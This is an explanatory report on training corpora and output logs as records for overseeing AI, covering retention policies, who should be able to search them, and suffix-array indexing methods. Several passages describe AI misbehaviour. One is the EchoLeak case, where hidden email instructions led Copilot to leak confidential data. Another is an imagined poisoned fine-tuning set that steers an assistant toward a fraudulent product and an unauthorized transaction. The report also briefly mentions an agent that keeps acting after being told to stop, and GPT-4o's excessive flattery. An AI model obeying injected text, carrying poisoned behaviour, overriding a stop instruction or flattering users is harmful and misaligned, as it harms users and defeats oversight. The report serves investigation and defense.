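# Searchable training data and retained output logs as tools for overseeing AI

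## Training corpora, output logs and what it means to search them

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, having learned from a vast number of examples what text is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as AI agents, which work through a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The companies that develop the models hold two large sets of records about them. The training corpus is all the data a model learned from. The output log stores what the model produced afterwards, together with the requests it was responding to.

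When a model does something harmful or odd, its training data and output logs are the obvious place to look for an explanation. People disagree about whether developers should have to make these records searchable, and about who besides the developer should be able to search them. In a memorandum on 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the human decisions around it. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memorandum creates no new duty to keep records. It does raise the question of whether companies can justify zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store a customer's prompts and responses after processing a request.

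### The layers of a training corpus

Developers count text in tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Most companies don't publish their corpora, so the clearest view comes from the few developers that publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, is one of them, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's corpus stage by stage.

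The bottom layer is the bulk text used in pretraining, the stage in which Olmo 3 learned to predict the next token across 5.9 trillion tokens. About 76% of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Academic PDFs supplied 14%, program code 7%, and mathematical web pages and papers nearly all the rest. Wikipedia supplied 0.04%. The developers then trained the model on smaller collections chosen for specific purposes, first 100 billion tokens of material such as code, mathematics and question-and-answer text, then up to 100 billion more to accustom it to long documents.

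The developers then taught the model to behave like an assistant, a stage called post-training. They began with example conversations, many of them synthetic, meaning that another AI model wrote them. Next they used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, from which the model learned to prefer the better one. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a task, such as a maths problem or a programming exercise, and writes its own attempts, and a grader rewards the ones that succeed. The developers supply only the tasks for this step, and the model produces the attempts, which it also learns from, during training.

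The later layers are far smaller. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier model from the same institute used 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining text, 34 billion from the middle stage and 1.6 billion from post-training. Post-training supplied roughly one token in 2,900. But the size of a dataset is a poor guide to its influence. Ettinger and colleagues held question-and-answer material back from pretraining partly because it tends to have an outsized effect on test results. A search tool that covers only the web text leaves out much of the data that developers chose specifically to shape behaviour.

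The leading commercial developers describe similar layers in far less detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. It lists crawled web pages, data from partners, material that experienced professionals wrote for training, synthetic data from OpenAI's earlier models, and users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, subject to opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also mentions prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and data from employees' use of internal-only models. Training corpora and output logs therefore overlap, since text a model writes for a user may be used to train its successor months later.

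### The kinds of output log

The unit of an output log is the transcript, the record of one model run: the inputs, the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering, its calls to tools, and its outputs. The log gathers many transcripts and attaches metadata such as the time, the account and the version of the model. (Usage varies. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and others, apply "log" to any record that arises when someone uses an AI system.)

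A chatbot's transcript may be a few messages long, but an agent's can also contain the commands it ran, their output and any error messages, and can be much longer. In one set of hacking exercises that Dubois and colleagues describe, each attempt could run to 2.5 million tokens. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that a single system may contain several models, so an investigator may need the log of each.

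Developers accumulate transcripts from several sources: public chats in the consumer app, requests that businesses send from their own software through a paid interface (API), the developer's own staff using the models, often as coding agents, and tests run by evaluators. Reinforcement learning also produces large numbers of attempts, which are model outputs used as training data. Privacy concerns differ greatly among these sources. A business customer's contract may forbid storage, while a test on invented tasks need not involve any customer.

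OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, shows some of these records in use. OpenAI built difficult safety tests to resemble hard cases from production conversations, and it used more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks in a simulation that compared Astra's misbehaviour with its predecessor's. It also runs automated monitors over all of Astra's internal and external tool use, but a monitor can check a run as it happens without leaving a log to search. A log matters when the monitor misses something, because somebody then has to go back and work out what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

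### One incident and three questions about it

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) follows one imagined incident throughout. A financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant that it bought from another company. The assistant has standing instructions, a store of reference documents, each customer's history, and a tool that can execute transactions. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually triggers a transaction that nobody authorised. The cause might be a corrupted entry in the document store, an instruction that an attacker hid in text the assistant read, a change of model version, or weak checks on the transaction tool. Or someone might have poisoned the fine-tuning data, the small specialised set on which the provider trained the model further.

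To find out what the model did, an investigator needs the transcripts. The transcript of the run that ended in the transaction should contain the client's request, the documents the assistant retrieved, any reasoning it wrote out and the exact tool call. If one of the retrieved documents praises the fraudulent product, the investigator will suspect the document store and may have little need to search the training data. Searching earlier transcripts for the product's name would also show when the assistant first recommended it and to how many clients. The firm can do much of this alone, because it holds the prompts, the document store and the record of tool calls.

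Now suppose that nothing in the transcripts explains the enthusiasm. The firm would then need to know whether the product appeared in the model's training data, but only the provider has the corpus. The provider can search it for the product's name and for the phrases the assistant kept using. A cluster of near-identical endorsements in the fine-tuning data would make poisoning the main suspicion. Finding nothing would be less conclusive, because a search for exact words misses paraphrases and translations.

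The same question arises when researchers want to know whether a model's test score can be trusted. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can mislead research as well as make products look better than they are. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments in which contaminated training data apparently made spurious rewards work as well as true ones, so the models were probably not learning from feedback as they seemed to be.

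Finding the endorsements in the training data does not show that they made the assistant recommend the product, because it might have done so without them. Data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a particular behaviour. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) points out that nobody knows for certain which example in a very large corpus was responsible, so there is nothing to check an attribution method against. For this reason, Liu and colleagues warn users of their search tool not to read a matching document as a cause of the model's output.

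In the imagined case, the provider could retrain the assistant without the suspect examples and see whether the steering stops. This is practical for a small fine-tuning set but much harder for a whole corpus. The main training of the larger Olmo 3 model, before any post-training, took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 processors. An outside regulator would be worse placed than either company. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that a regulator who could see only the harmful outputs would have to reason from the behaviour of a stand-in model and would reach a much less confident conclusion. The regulator could ask the provider for more evidence, but there is no standard procedure for handing it over.

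### Keeping, indexing, querying and disclosing

Arguments about "access to the data" often conflate four separate things. The most basic is whether the developer keeps a record at all. Under zero data retention, it chooses not to, and no search method can later recover what was never kept. Otherwise, the developer sets a retention period, which is how long it holds a log before deleting it.

A record may be kept and still be useless in practice, because nobody can read trillions of tokens for every question. An index is a data structure that a developer builds once over a corpus so that later searches don't have to scan all of it. Liu and colleagues built one over the 4.6 trillion tokens their model was trained on. Given an answer of about 450 tokens, their system takes about 4.5 seconds to find the passages that appear word for word in the corpus and return the documents that contain them.

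Logs need similar preparation. Dubois and colleagues filtered an archive of agent tests into a database of 1,247 transcripts, which an analyst can sort by model, task and outcome. They then looked for cases where the agent had refused its task by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few and missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways. An index makes a search fast, but how complete the results are depends on what the analyst is looking for.

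Query access means being able to get answers from a body of records without receiving a copy. The Allen Institute's public website gives visitors query access to the training corpora of several Olmo models. In principle, a company could offer the same for a corpus it keeps private. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) recommends a very limited version, in which providers voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected content from a particular internet domain.

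The Commission's notice requires only limited disclosure. Providers must publish a narrative summary of their training data and place its size in one of three broad bands. They need not identify individual works, and the EU's AI Office will not check work by work whether specific content went into a model. Readers of OpenAI's summary can therefore learn that GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but not whether a given web page or exam question was included. A developer could equally do the opposite, indexing all its training data and searching it daily while telling the public nothing.

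### Records that never existed

Some records are missing from the start. The largest gap concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that encode what the model learned, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer then receives no transcripts and cannot filter the outputs. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) add in *Getting Your Indices in a Row* that users can remove a model's safety training by training it further. They conclude that examining and curating the training data is the only reliable route to safety. That seems too strong as a general rule, but the corpus may well be the only one of the two records that the developer of an openly released model has.

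Others may hold parts of the missing log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) observes that both the company deploying an agent and the companies whose tools it uses can keep records. A bank, for example, can log an agent's payment request regardless of which model sent it. These records may be hard to assemble, however, because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, the signs of an incident can be scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, none of whom sees all of them. Even where a developer runs the model itself, the full text the model is processing at a given moment and its internal calculations on that text are lost unless somebody arranges to save them.

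Training data has gaps of a different sort, because developers filter and resample the text they collect before training a model on it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and cut them to 9.7 billion by discarding junk and duplicates. They then sampled different sources at different rates. For example, 137 billion tokens of code became 409 billion in the final mixture, so the model was trained on each piece of code about three times on average. Only this procedure produces the text in its final form and order, and a developer may never store the result. Even this unusually open team describes its published mixtures as "reconstructions" of the data it sampled during training.

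A search over source data can therefore mislead. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed 8.6 trillion tokens of source data for Apertus, a Swiss open model trained on 15.2 trillion tokens. The training run used only samples from the datasets they indexed. Before training, the Apertus team also removed websites that had opted out and replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. A match in such an index shows that the text was in the source data, but not that the model was trained on it.

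The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning are the easiest to lose, since a developer can keep the tasks and the finished model but discard the attempts. European rules allow broadly similar gaps. The Commission's template lets providers omit "dynamic datasets" when they estimate the size of their training data. For models on the market before August 2025, providers may also leave blanks in the summary, with a justification, where the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve.

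## Four views on who should be able to search them

There are four views on who should be able to search these records: anyone, investigators, whomever the developer chooses, or no one, because the developer should not have kept them. Few people hold the same view for every kind of record. Someone can consistently want a model's training data open to the public and its users' conversations deleted within an hour.

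### Public search

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lets anyone search the training data of its Olmo models. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) defends this policy by arguing that a developer can assure the public that its model is safe or reliable, but "trust comes from allowing independent researchers to examine the evidence". An outsider who can only send prompts to a model sees how it behaves, but needs the training data to tell whether it worked out an exam answer or remembered it.

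Ai2 supports the argument with outside research. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used Olmo models and their data to study demographic bias in clinical applications. They also checked whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. A third group, including scientists at a cancer centre, searched the data to study how models reason about drug names.

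Ai2 says that a fully open model was essential in all these cases. The researchers needed only the data, though, which a developer could have given them under a confidentiality agreement. The case for opening the data to everyone is that other people can then reproduce or challenge the findings, and researchers can study a question, such as one about drug names, without first persuading a company that it deserves the company's time.

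Universities and small laboratories can't rebuild a large model from scratch, so Ai2 also worries that a few companies will set the direction of the field unless others can work from open data and code. Without them, Ai2 writes in *Open by design* (2026), "researchers are left studying a black box". The US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia have awarded the institute $152 million to build open AI infrastructure for science.

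Others have made a similar case in court. California requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is suing to overturn the requirement. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence and a group of prominent researchers sided with the state. They told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data, and that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). In the Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, a legal fellow at that free-speech organisation argues that the companies building these systems "shouldn't also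 be the ones deciding what the public ...". But all these people are defending a summary, which discloses far less than a search engine over the whole corpus would.

Ai2's most ambitious claim is that users can inspect Olmo 3's reasoning and "trace those behaviors back to the data and training decisions that produced them" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). Liu and colleagues claim less for their search tool, OLMoTrace, whose matches don't establish causes. They also acknowledge that the tool makes copyrighted text, personal information and toxic material in the corpus easier to find. OLMoTrace would work for any model whose provider has the full training data, so a commercial developer could offer the same kind of search.

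### Inspector access

In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public advisories described what had happened but did not explain why the model had obeyed the email. Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan use the case in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* to show how little an outsider can conclude from public information. Copilot might have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out. They would also need a record of changes to Copilot's defences to judge whether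 the fix was adequate.

Microsoft could hardly publish all that, because it would contain someone's mail and quite possibly details that would help another attacker. The main argument for inspector access is that the records that best explain an incident are often ones the public shouldn't see. The three researchers therefore want developers, and the companies that deploy their models, to store complete records of inputs and outputs by default and give them to investigators on request. An ordinary incident report would contain only a redacted version. The public databases that collect AI incidents draw largely on news articles and voluntary submissions, and don't contain the logs.

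The researchers argue against leaving investigations to the developer alone, although it has the logs and knows the system best. They say developers "have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally", and that each developer sees only its own incidents, while a regulator could compare cases across companies. A developer may also struggle to explain its own model's behaviour. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company concluded that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might have combined to cause it. The researchers point to aviation, where accident analysts classify causes at four levels, from the unsafe act up to the organisation's practices, and draw on extensive reports of near misses as well as accidents.

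Sidhu and colleagues observe that AI has no widely adopted equivalent for near misses. They want records complete enough for an outsider to verify what happened, with any later change or deletion detectable and every access logged. They also want companies to collect only the personal data that is strictly necessary, and they admit that these aims conflict, because removing sensitive details may remove the step that explains the incident. They propose balancing the two according to the system's risk and the company's legal obligations. This leaves the hardest decision, which details to keep, to whoever designs the log.

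*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* more clearly favors keeping everything, at least for a while. It recommends an initial storage period that a company could extend when an investigation begins. The initial period would be longer for agents doing riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions. It accepts that some customers will have zero data retention but suggests restricting who qualifies.

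If only a regulator sees the full records, the public has to trust the regulator, and the regulator may lack the technical expertise to interpret them. The three researchers concede this and suggest partial public releases or regular reports on incident trends. Someone who favours public search would object that this merely replaces a developer's assurances with an official's. That objection is fair for training data but much weaker for a log full of private email, which few people would want made public.

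### Developer discretion

Most AI companies practise developer discretion without arguing for it. xAI argued for it at length in its December 2025 complaint against California (quoted extensively in PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*). Developers compete partly by finding good sources of data that their rivals are not using. xAI argues that if OpenAI discovered xAI was training on an important dataset OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it, and that xAI would do the same in reverse. xAI therefore calls the datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It argues that a government that forces a company to reveal them is taking the company's property without paying for it.

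xAI also doubts that the public would gain anything. A consumer can't tell whether a model for driving directions is better for having trained on ten thousand road maps instead of one thousand, and would do better to try the product. The company says it already publishes what people can use, such as tests of whether its models show political bias or give wrong answers under pressure. Competitors, by contrast, have both the means and the motive to exploit a list of sources.

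xAI directed all this at a published summary. A public search box would expose much more, because a rival could feed it sentences from one website after another and work out the list of sources for itself. So if the trade-secret argument is sound, it counts more heavily against public search than against the law xAI is suing over.

Sokhansanj points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder to claim that compliance gives away secrets. But a general summary that gives little away is weak evidence about what a full search would reveal. A federal court has refused to suspend the law for now, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic in *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI's appeal was still undecided on 28 November 2026, according to Popular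 AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The argument is much weaker against inspector access. Sokhansanj notes that a law can direct disclosures to regulators and let companies remove trade secrets from the public version, which reduces the legal problem without eliminating it. To show how sensitive training data is, xAI's complaint cites court orders in cases involving OpenAI and Perplexity that marked such data "Attorneys' Eyes Only". Under that label, the other side's lawyers can examine material without making it public. xAI also describes limiting staff access by role and sending an alert when someone opens or moves certain datasets. An inspector could work under the same controls.

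Companies also have reason to be cautious because a searchable corpus could help people sue them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that the New York Times found one of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles, and that uncertainty about liability discourages organisations from documenting and sharing what they know. This explains why a company would want to keep its corpus closed, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to agree, except where the corpus contains private details about people who would be harmed if strangers could search for those details.

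A developer with discretion over its logs may keep more than customers want. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. In an August 2026 risk report, the company predicted that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It added that the policy posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

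This case shows the strengths of developer discretion. The company that runs the model sees the attacks first and can change its retention policy far sooner than a legislature could. Anthropic was also willing to accept the downsides of its decision, which makes its safety reasoning easier to believe. But the arrangement depends on each company's judgement, and companies differ. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of eleven developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents, though some of the others may have one that they haven't described.

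### Minimal retention

Suppose a hospital has promised its patients confidentiality and uses a language model to summarise their notes. If the model's provider keeps the requests, a copy of the notes stays on another company's computers, where the hospital can't protect it. For as long as that copy exists, the hospital has to rely on any promises the provider makes about strong security and strict rules for staff. If the provider deletes the notes as soon as it has processed them, nobody can steal them from the provider, its employees can't browse them, and a court can't order it to hand them over.

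Business customers have raised this kind of concern directly with developers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) reports that the company's customers handle financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research, and that for many of them, letting a provider keep sensitive content would conflict with their security obligations or commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI sells zero data retention and was announcing it as an alternative to a rival's policy, so it had an incentive to present the demand as strong. However, Anthropic also expected resistance from this kind of customer.

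Privacy advocates apply the argument to individuals, who have less bargaining power than a bank. A user may have agreed to some form of storage, but a patient or colleague whose details appear in the prompt usually hasn't. Replacing names with codes gives only limited protection. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had tried to anonymise. Deletion is the safer default if anonymisation can fail years later, when attackers have better tools or other data to compare with the anonymised data.

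Deletion also protects people with bad intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. On its own, either question could come from someone trying to protect the software. An agent may also go wrong gradually during a long task, for example by continuing to act after the user has told it to stop.

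OpenAI would let automated systems examine related interactions while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the customer controls. Its staff would receive a limited warning but never the text. This changes the original position somewhat, because the content is now kept, though OpenAI cannot read it. A thief or a court might still get it from the customer. OpenAI also makes an exception to zero retention for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

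### Where one organisation holds two views

OpenAI and Anthropic are much closer on corpora than on logs. Neither lets the public search its training data, so in practice both exercise developer discretion over corpora. Sokhansanj finds OpenAI's summary under the California law particularly general. The companies disagree about retaining business customers' logs for their most capable models, which Anthropic insists on and OpenAI offers to do without. Axios notes that OpenAI's offer leaves out people on ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, whose existing data settings don't change.

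Ai2's list of what a fully open release should include covers training data, code, intermediate versions of the model, evaluations and documentation, but not users' conversations. This makes sense because a pretraining corpus is mostly text that people had already put on the web, while a log is mostly text that they meant for one recipient. The distinction weakens once a developer trains on its users' chats, because publishing the corpus would then publish part of the log.

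*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* asks for full records of what an agent did, but for much less information about its model's training data. Developers should keep documentation of the training data and a record of what changed between versions, and share both with investigators. In serious cases, investigators might also get secure access to the model itself. The paper does not ask for investigators to be able to search the whole corpus. In the imagined case of the financial assistant that recommended a fraudulent product, an investigator with this access could learn that the provider had added a new fine-tuning set shortly before the problem began, but would still have to ask the provider to look inside it.

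### The questions on which they disagree

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many exposed medical records one prevented cyberattack is worth, and no experiment will settle it. Much of it, though, depends on matters of fact:

1. Can a developer make trillions of words searchable at a tolerable cost, and does the search find the same idea in different words? A tool that is cheap and thorough would leave commercial secrecy and the exposure of private text as the main objections to corpus search.

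2. Can anyone show that particular training data caused a particular behaviour? Ai2's promise to trace behaviour back to its origins depends on this. If a search can only suggest where to look, xAI's advice to judge models by their outputs becomes more persuasive.

3. How reliably can a search reveal that a model saw the test questions during training? Test scores inform decisions about safety as well as sales, so an undetected leak could mislead a regulator as easily as a customer.

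4. How much can outsiders already learn about training data from published summaries, legal disclosures and experiments on the finished model? The more they can learn without a search, the harder it is to justify the loss of trade secrets.

5. What did developers find when they searched their own logs in 2026, and would they have found it without stored transcripts? Developer discretion assumes that companies look hard and act on what they see. Minimal retention assumes that they could give up most of these records without losing much.

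6. What does a log have to contain to explain an incident, how long does a developer need to keep it, and what does that cost? Thirty days is enough only if somebody notices the problem within thirty days.

7. Can a developer keep logs that are useful for safety without exposing the people in them? If encryption and automated review work well enough, a hospital might accept storage that it would now refuse. If they don't, every extra day of retention adds risk for users.

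8. Would outside investigators find things that developers miss, and could they trust the records they received? An inspector who sees only what the company selected, or who can't tell whether somebody has altered the log, may add little to the company's own account.

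## How a corpus of trillions of words is indexed

A developer can make the text of its training corpus searchable for a small fraction of what it spent on training. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web, which would have taken a single server 50 days. The text amounts to roughly 12 trillion tokens, about the scale OpenAI gives for GPT-6 Astra's training text.

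The search methods that need little computation find only exact wording, but a document a model learned from may share no phrase with what the model later writes. Search by meaning is also possible at this scale, but it takes more computation and still misses many relevant documents.

### Sorting every ending of the text

A suffix array makes a text quick to search by listing its suffixes in alphabetical order, like the entries in a dictionary. A suffix is everything from one position in the text to the end, and every position has one. The array stores only where each suffix starts, because the words can be read from the text itself.

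Suppose that one of the planted endorsements in the imagined financial assistant's training data reads "buy the fund now because the fund pays". It has eight words, so it has eight suffixes:

| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end | Word just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | because the fund pays | now |
| 2 | 1 | buy the fund now because the fund pays | (none) |
| 3 | 3 | fund now because the fund pays | the |
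| 4 | 7 | fund pays | the |
| 5 | 4 | now because the fund pays | fund |
| 6 | 8 | pays | fund |
| 7 | 2 | the fund now because the fund pays | buy |
| 8 | 6 | the fund pays | because |

The suffix array is the second column: 5, 1, 3, 7, 4, 8, 2, 6. To find "the fund", a program looks near the middle, at row 4, which begins with "fund pays". "The fund" comes later in the alphabet, so the program can rule out rows 1 to 4. It then tries row 6, "pays", which is also too early. Rows 7 and 8 both begin with "the fund". Matches are always next to each other in the sorted list, so the program needs to find only the first and last to determine that the phrase occurs twice, at words 2 and 6.

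A binary search of the sorted suffixes halves the number left to check at each step, so searching a trillion suffixes takes about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one more.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine on this principle. It uses seven bytes per token of the corpus, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. Indexing 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processors and used 10 terabytes of disk. The engine can then count any phrase, however long or common, in under 20 milliseconds on average. The older approach was to store a table of every short run of tokens with its count. For the same corpus, a table of five-token runs would fill 28 terabytes and couldn't be used to count runs of six or more.

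Infini-gram can also search for two phrases near each other, but these searches are less reliable. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for the public search service, the engine by default examines only a random 50,000 documents when a phrase is more common than that. A search for "birds" together with "oil" can therefore return a count of zero, which an investigator unaware of the limit could easily take to mean that the two words never appear near each other in the corpus.

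### Compressing the text and searching it backwards

A suffix array takes more space than the text it indexes. The FM-index, which geneticists have long used to search DNA sequences, takes less, and the original text can then be discarded. It relies on the last column of the table above, which lists the word just before each suffix. That column contains every word of the sentence except the last, in a new order that puts the two copies of "the" together and the two copies of "fund" together. Copies of a word tend to end up together because suffixes that begin alike tend to follow the same word, and this repetition makes the column easy to compress. A real FM-index also adds an end marker to the text, and the marker's row supplies the missing last word, "pays".

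The column also lets a program search without the text, starting from the end of the phrase. To find "because the fund", the program begins with "fund", which starts rows 3 and 4. The last column has "the" in both rows, so "the fund" occurs twice.

The program now finds the rows that begin with those two copies of "the". Six words in the sentence come before "the" in the alphabet, so the first copy of "the" in the last column is the one that begins row 7, and the second is the one that begins row 8. In those rows the last column has "buy" and "because". Only one of them matches the phrase, so the whole phrase occurs once. The program needed only the compressed column and some running counts. It can rebuild any passage the same way, by stepping backwards from word to word.

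Xu and colleagues' system, Infini-gram mini, indexes text by character instead of by word. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text starting there. It stores only every 32nd entry of this array and computes the others as needed. The index, which includes a compressed copy of the text, is 44% of the size of the original.

The drawback is that searches are slow. On the largest corpus that Xu and colleagues tested, 16.7 terabytes, counting a ten-character string takes 0.4 seconds and counting a thousand-character string takes 25 seconds. Retrieving a passage of 3,000 characters takes about 4.5 seconds, because the program has to rebuild it one character at a time from scattered places on the disk. Searching for two phrases together is impractical. These limits are acceptable for an investigator with a few hundred questions, but probably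 not for a service that checks every answer a chatbot gives.

### From a model's answer to the matching documents

OLMoTrace, the Allen Institute's tool for comparing an Olmo model's answer with its training data, uses an infini-gram index of 3.2 billion documents. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the corpus. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word, and the tool drops any stretch that lies inside a longer one.
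2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To score a stretch, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens of the answer, or about 23 for a typical answer of 450 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and passages that come from the same document.
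5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query, giving rare words more weight. The query here is the user's question plus the model's answer.

The first step would be very slow if the program tried every possible stretch. Liu and colleagues found a faster method. For each token in the answer, the program searches for all the text from that token to the end. That text is almost never in the corpus, but the binary search still ends at the place in the sorted list where it would have been. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest possible opening with the text, so a single search finds the longest match from that token.

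The service runs on a machine with 64 virtual processors, no graphics processors and 40 terabytes of solid-state disk, and its speed is limited by the disks. Each token of the answer requires a search of about 40 steps, with two disk reads per step, in each of the corpus's 12 pieces, or about 960 reads in total. The disks can handle 80,000 reads a second, so a 100-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds. The average response time is about 4.5 seconds, which is close to what this calculation predicts for an answer of typical length.

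When an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found those words in the corpus and linked to web pages that contained them. In another case, the model solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one line of the calculation in the post-training data.

The stretches of text that the tool selects average only 10.4 tokens, or about eight words, according to *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the lead developer of infini-gram and OLMoTrace. Stretches this short can easily match by accident. When Liu and colleagues had another language model grade the top-ranked documents, which users see first, it judged 63% relevant to the conversation and the rest off topic or only loosely related.

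### The systems compared

Ordinary search engines instead use an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. Lucene, a widely used open-source search library, uses this structure, and so does Elasticsearch, which is built on Lucene. These engines allow looser matches than a suffix array. For their index of the Apertus corpus, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues set Elasticsearch to ignore capitalization and accents. They could also let it allow extra words between search terms, so that a search for "climate change" would find "climate and change".

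Two systems are designed to combine some of this flexibility with the scale of a suffix array. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches for phrases whose words are similar to those in the query. *InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) uses a language model to suggest related terms, then looks them up with infini-gram.

The table gives the figures each team reported. For Lucene and InfiniSearch, the size relative to the text is an estimate that assumes 3.8 bytes of text per token.

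| System | Corpus | Index size relative to text | Hardware | Build time | Query time | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 128 processors, 1 TB memory | 2 days | Under 0.02 s to count | Exact tokens |
| infini-gram mini | 46 TB | 0.44 times | 128 processors, 2 TB memory | 50 days | 0.4 to 25 s to count | Exact characters |
| Elasticsearch | 8.6 trillion tokens | 1.1 to 2.8 times | Swiss national supercomputer | 6 days for the 12.7 TB of English web text | Longer for longer phrases | Words and phrases, with gaps or variant spellings |
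| Lucene | 33 billion tokens | About 1 times | 60 processor cores, 256 GB memory | 13 minutes | 0.4 s | Documents that share words with the query |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 1.4 trillion tokens | 3.2 times | 128 processors, 1 TB memory | 54 hours | 0.09 s (median) | Phrases made of similar words |
| InfiniSearch | 33 billion tokens | About 2.6 times | 60 processor cores, 256 GB memory | 73 minutes | 33 s, before final ranking | Suggested terms, alone or in combination |

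The systems were tested on corpora and machines too different to allow a ranking. Yoneda and colleagues, however, ran several of them on the same machine and corpus. Infini-gram took 61 hours to build its index, and SoftMatcha 2 found exact phrases about 33 times faster than infini-gram did. Infini-gram mini ran out of time before it finished. It would have needed about five days at the speed Xu and colleagues report, so the result probably reflects the time limit more than the system.

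Infini-gram's index is less than twice the size of the text, not six times as Xu and colleagues report. It takes seven bytes per token, against 3.8 bytes of text per token, and Yoneda and colleagues measured 9.9 terabytes of index for 6.7 terabytes of text. A factor of six would fit a suffix array with an entry for every character, but infini-gram has one for every token. Infini-gram mini therefore reduces the index size by a factor closer to four than to the twelve that Liu's thesis gives.

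### Early tools and the public indexes that remain

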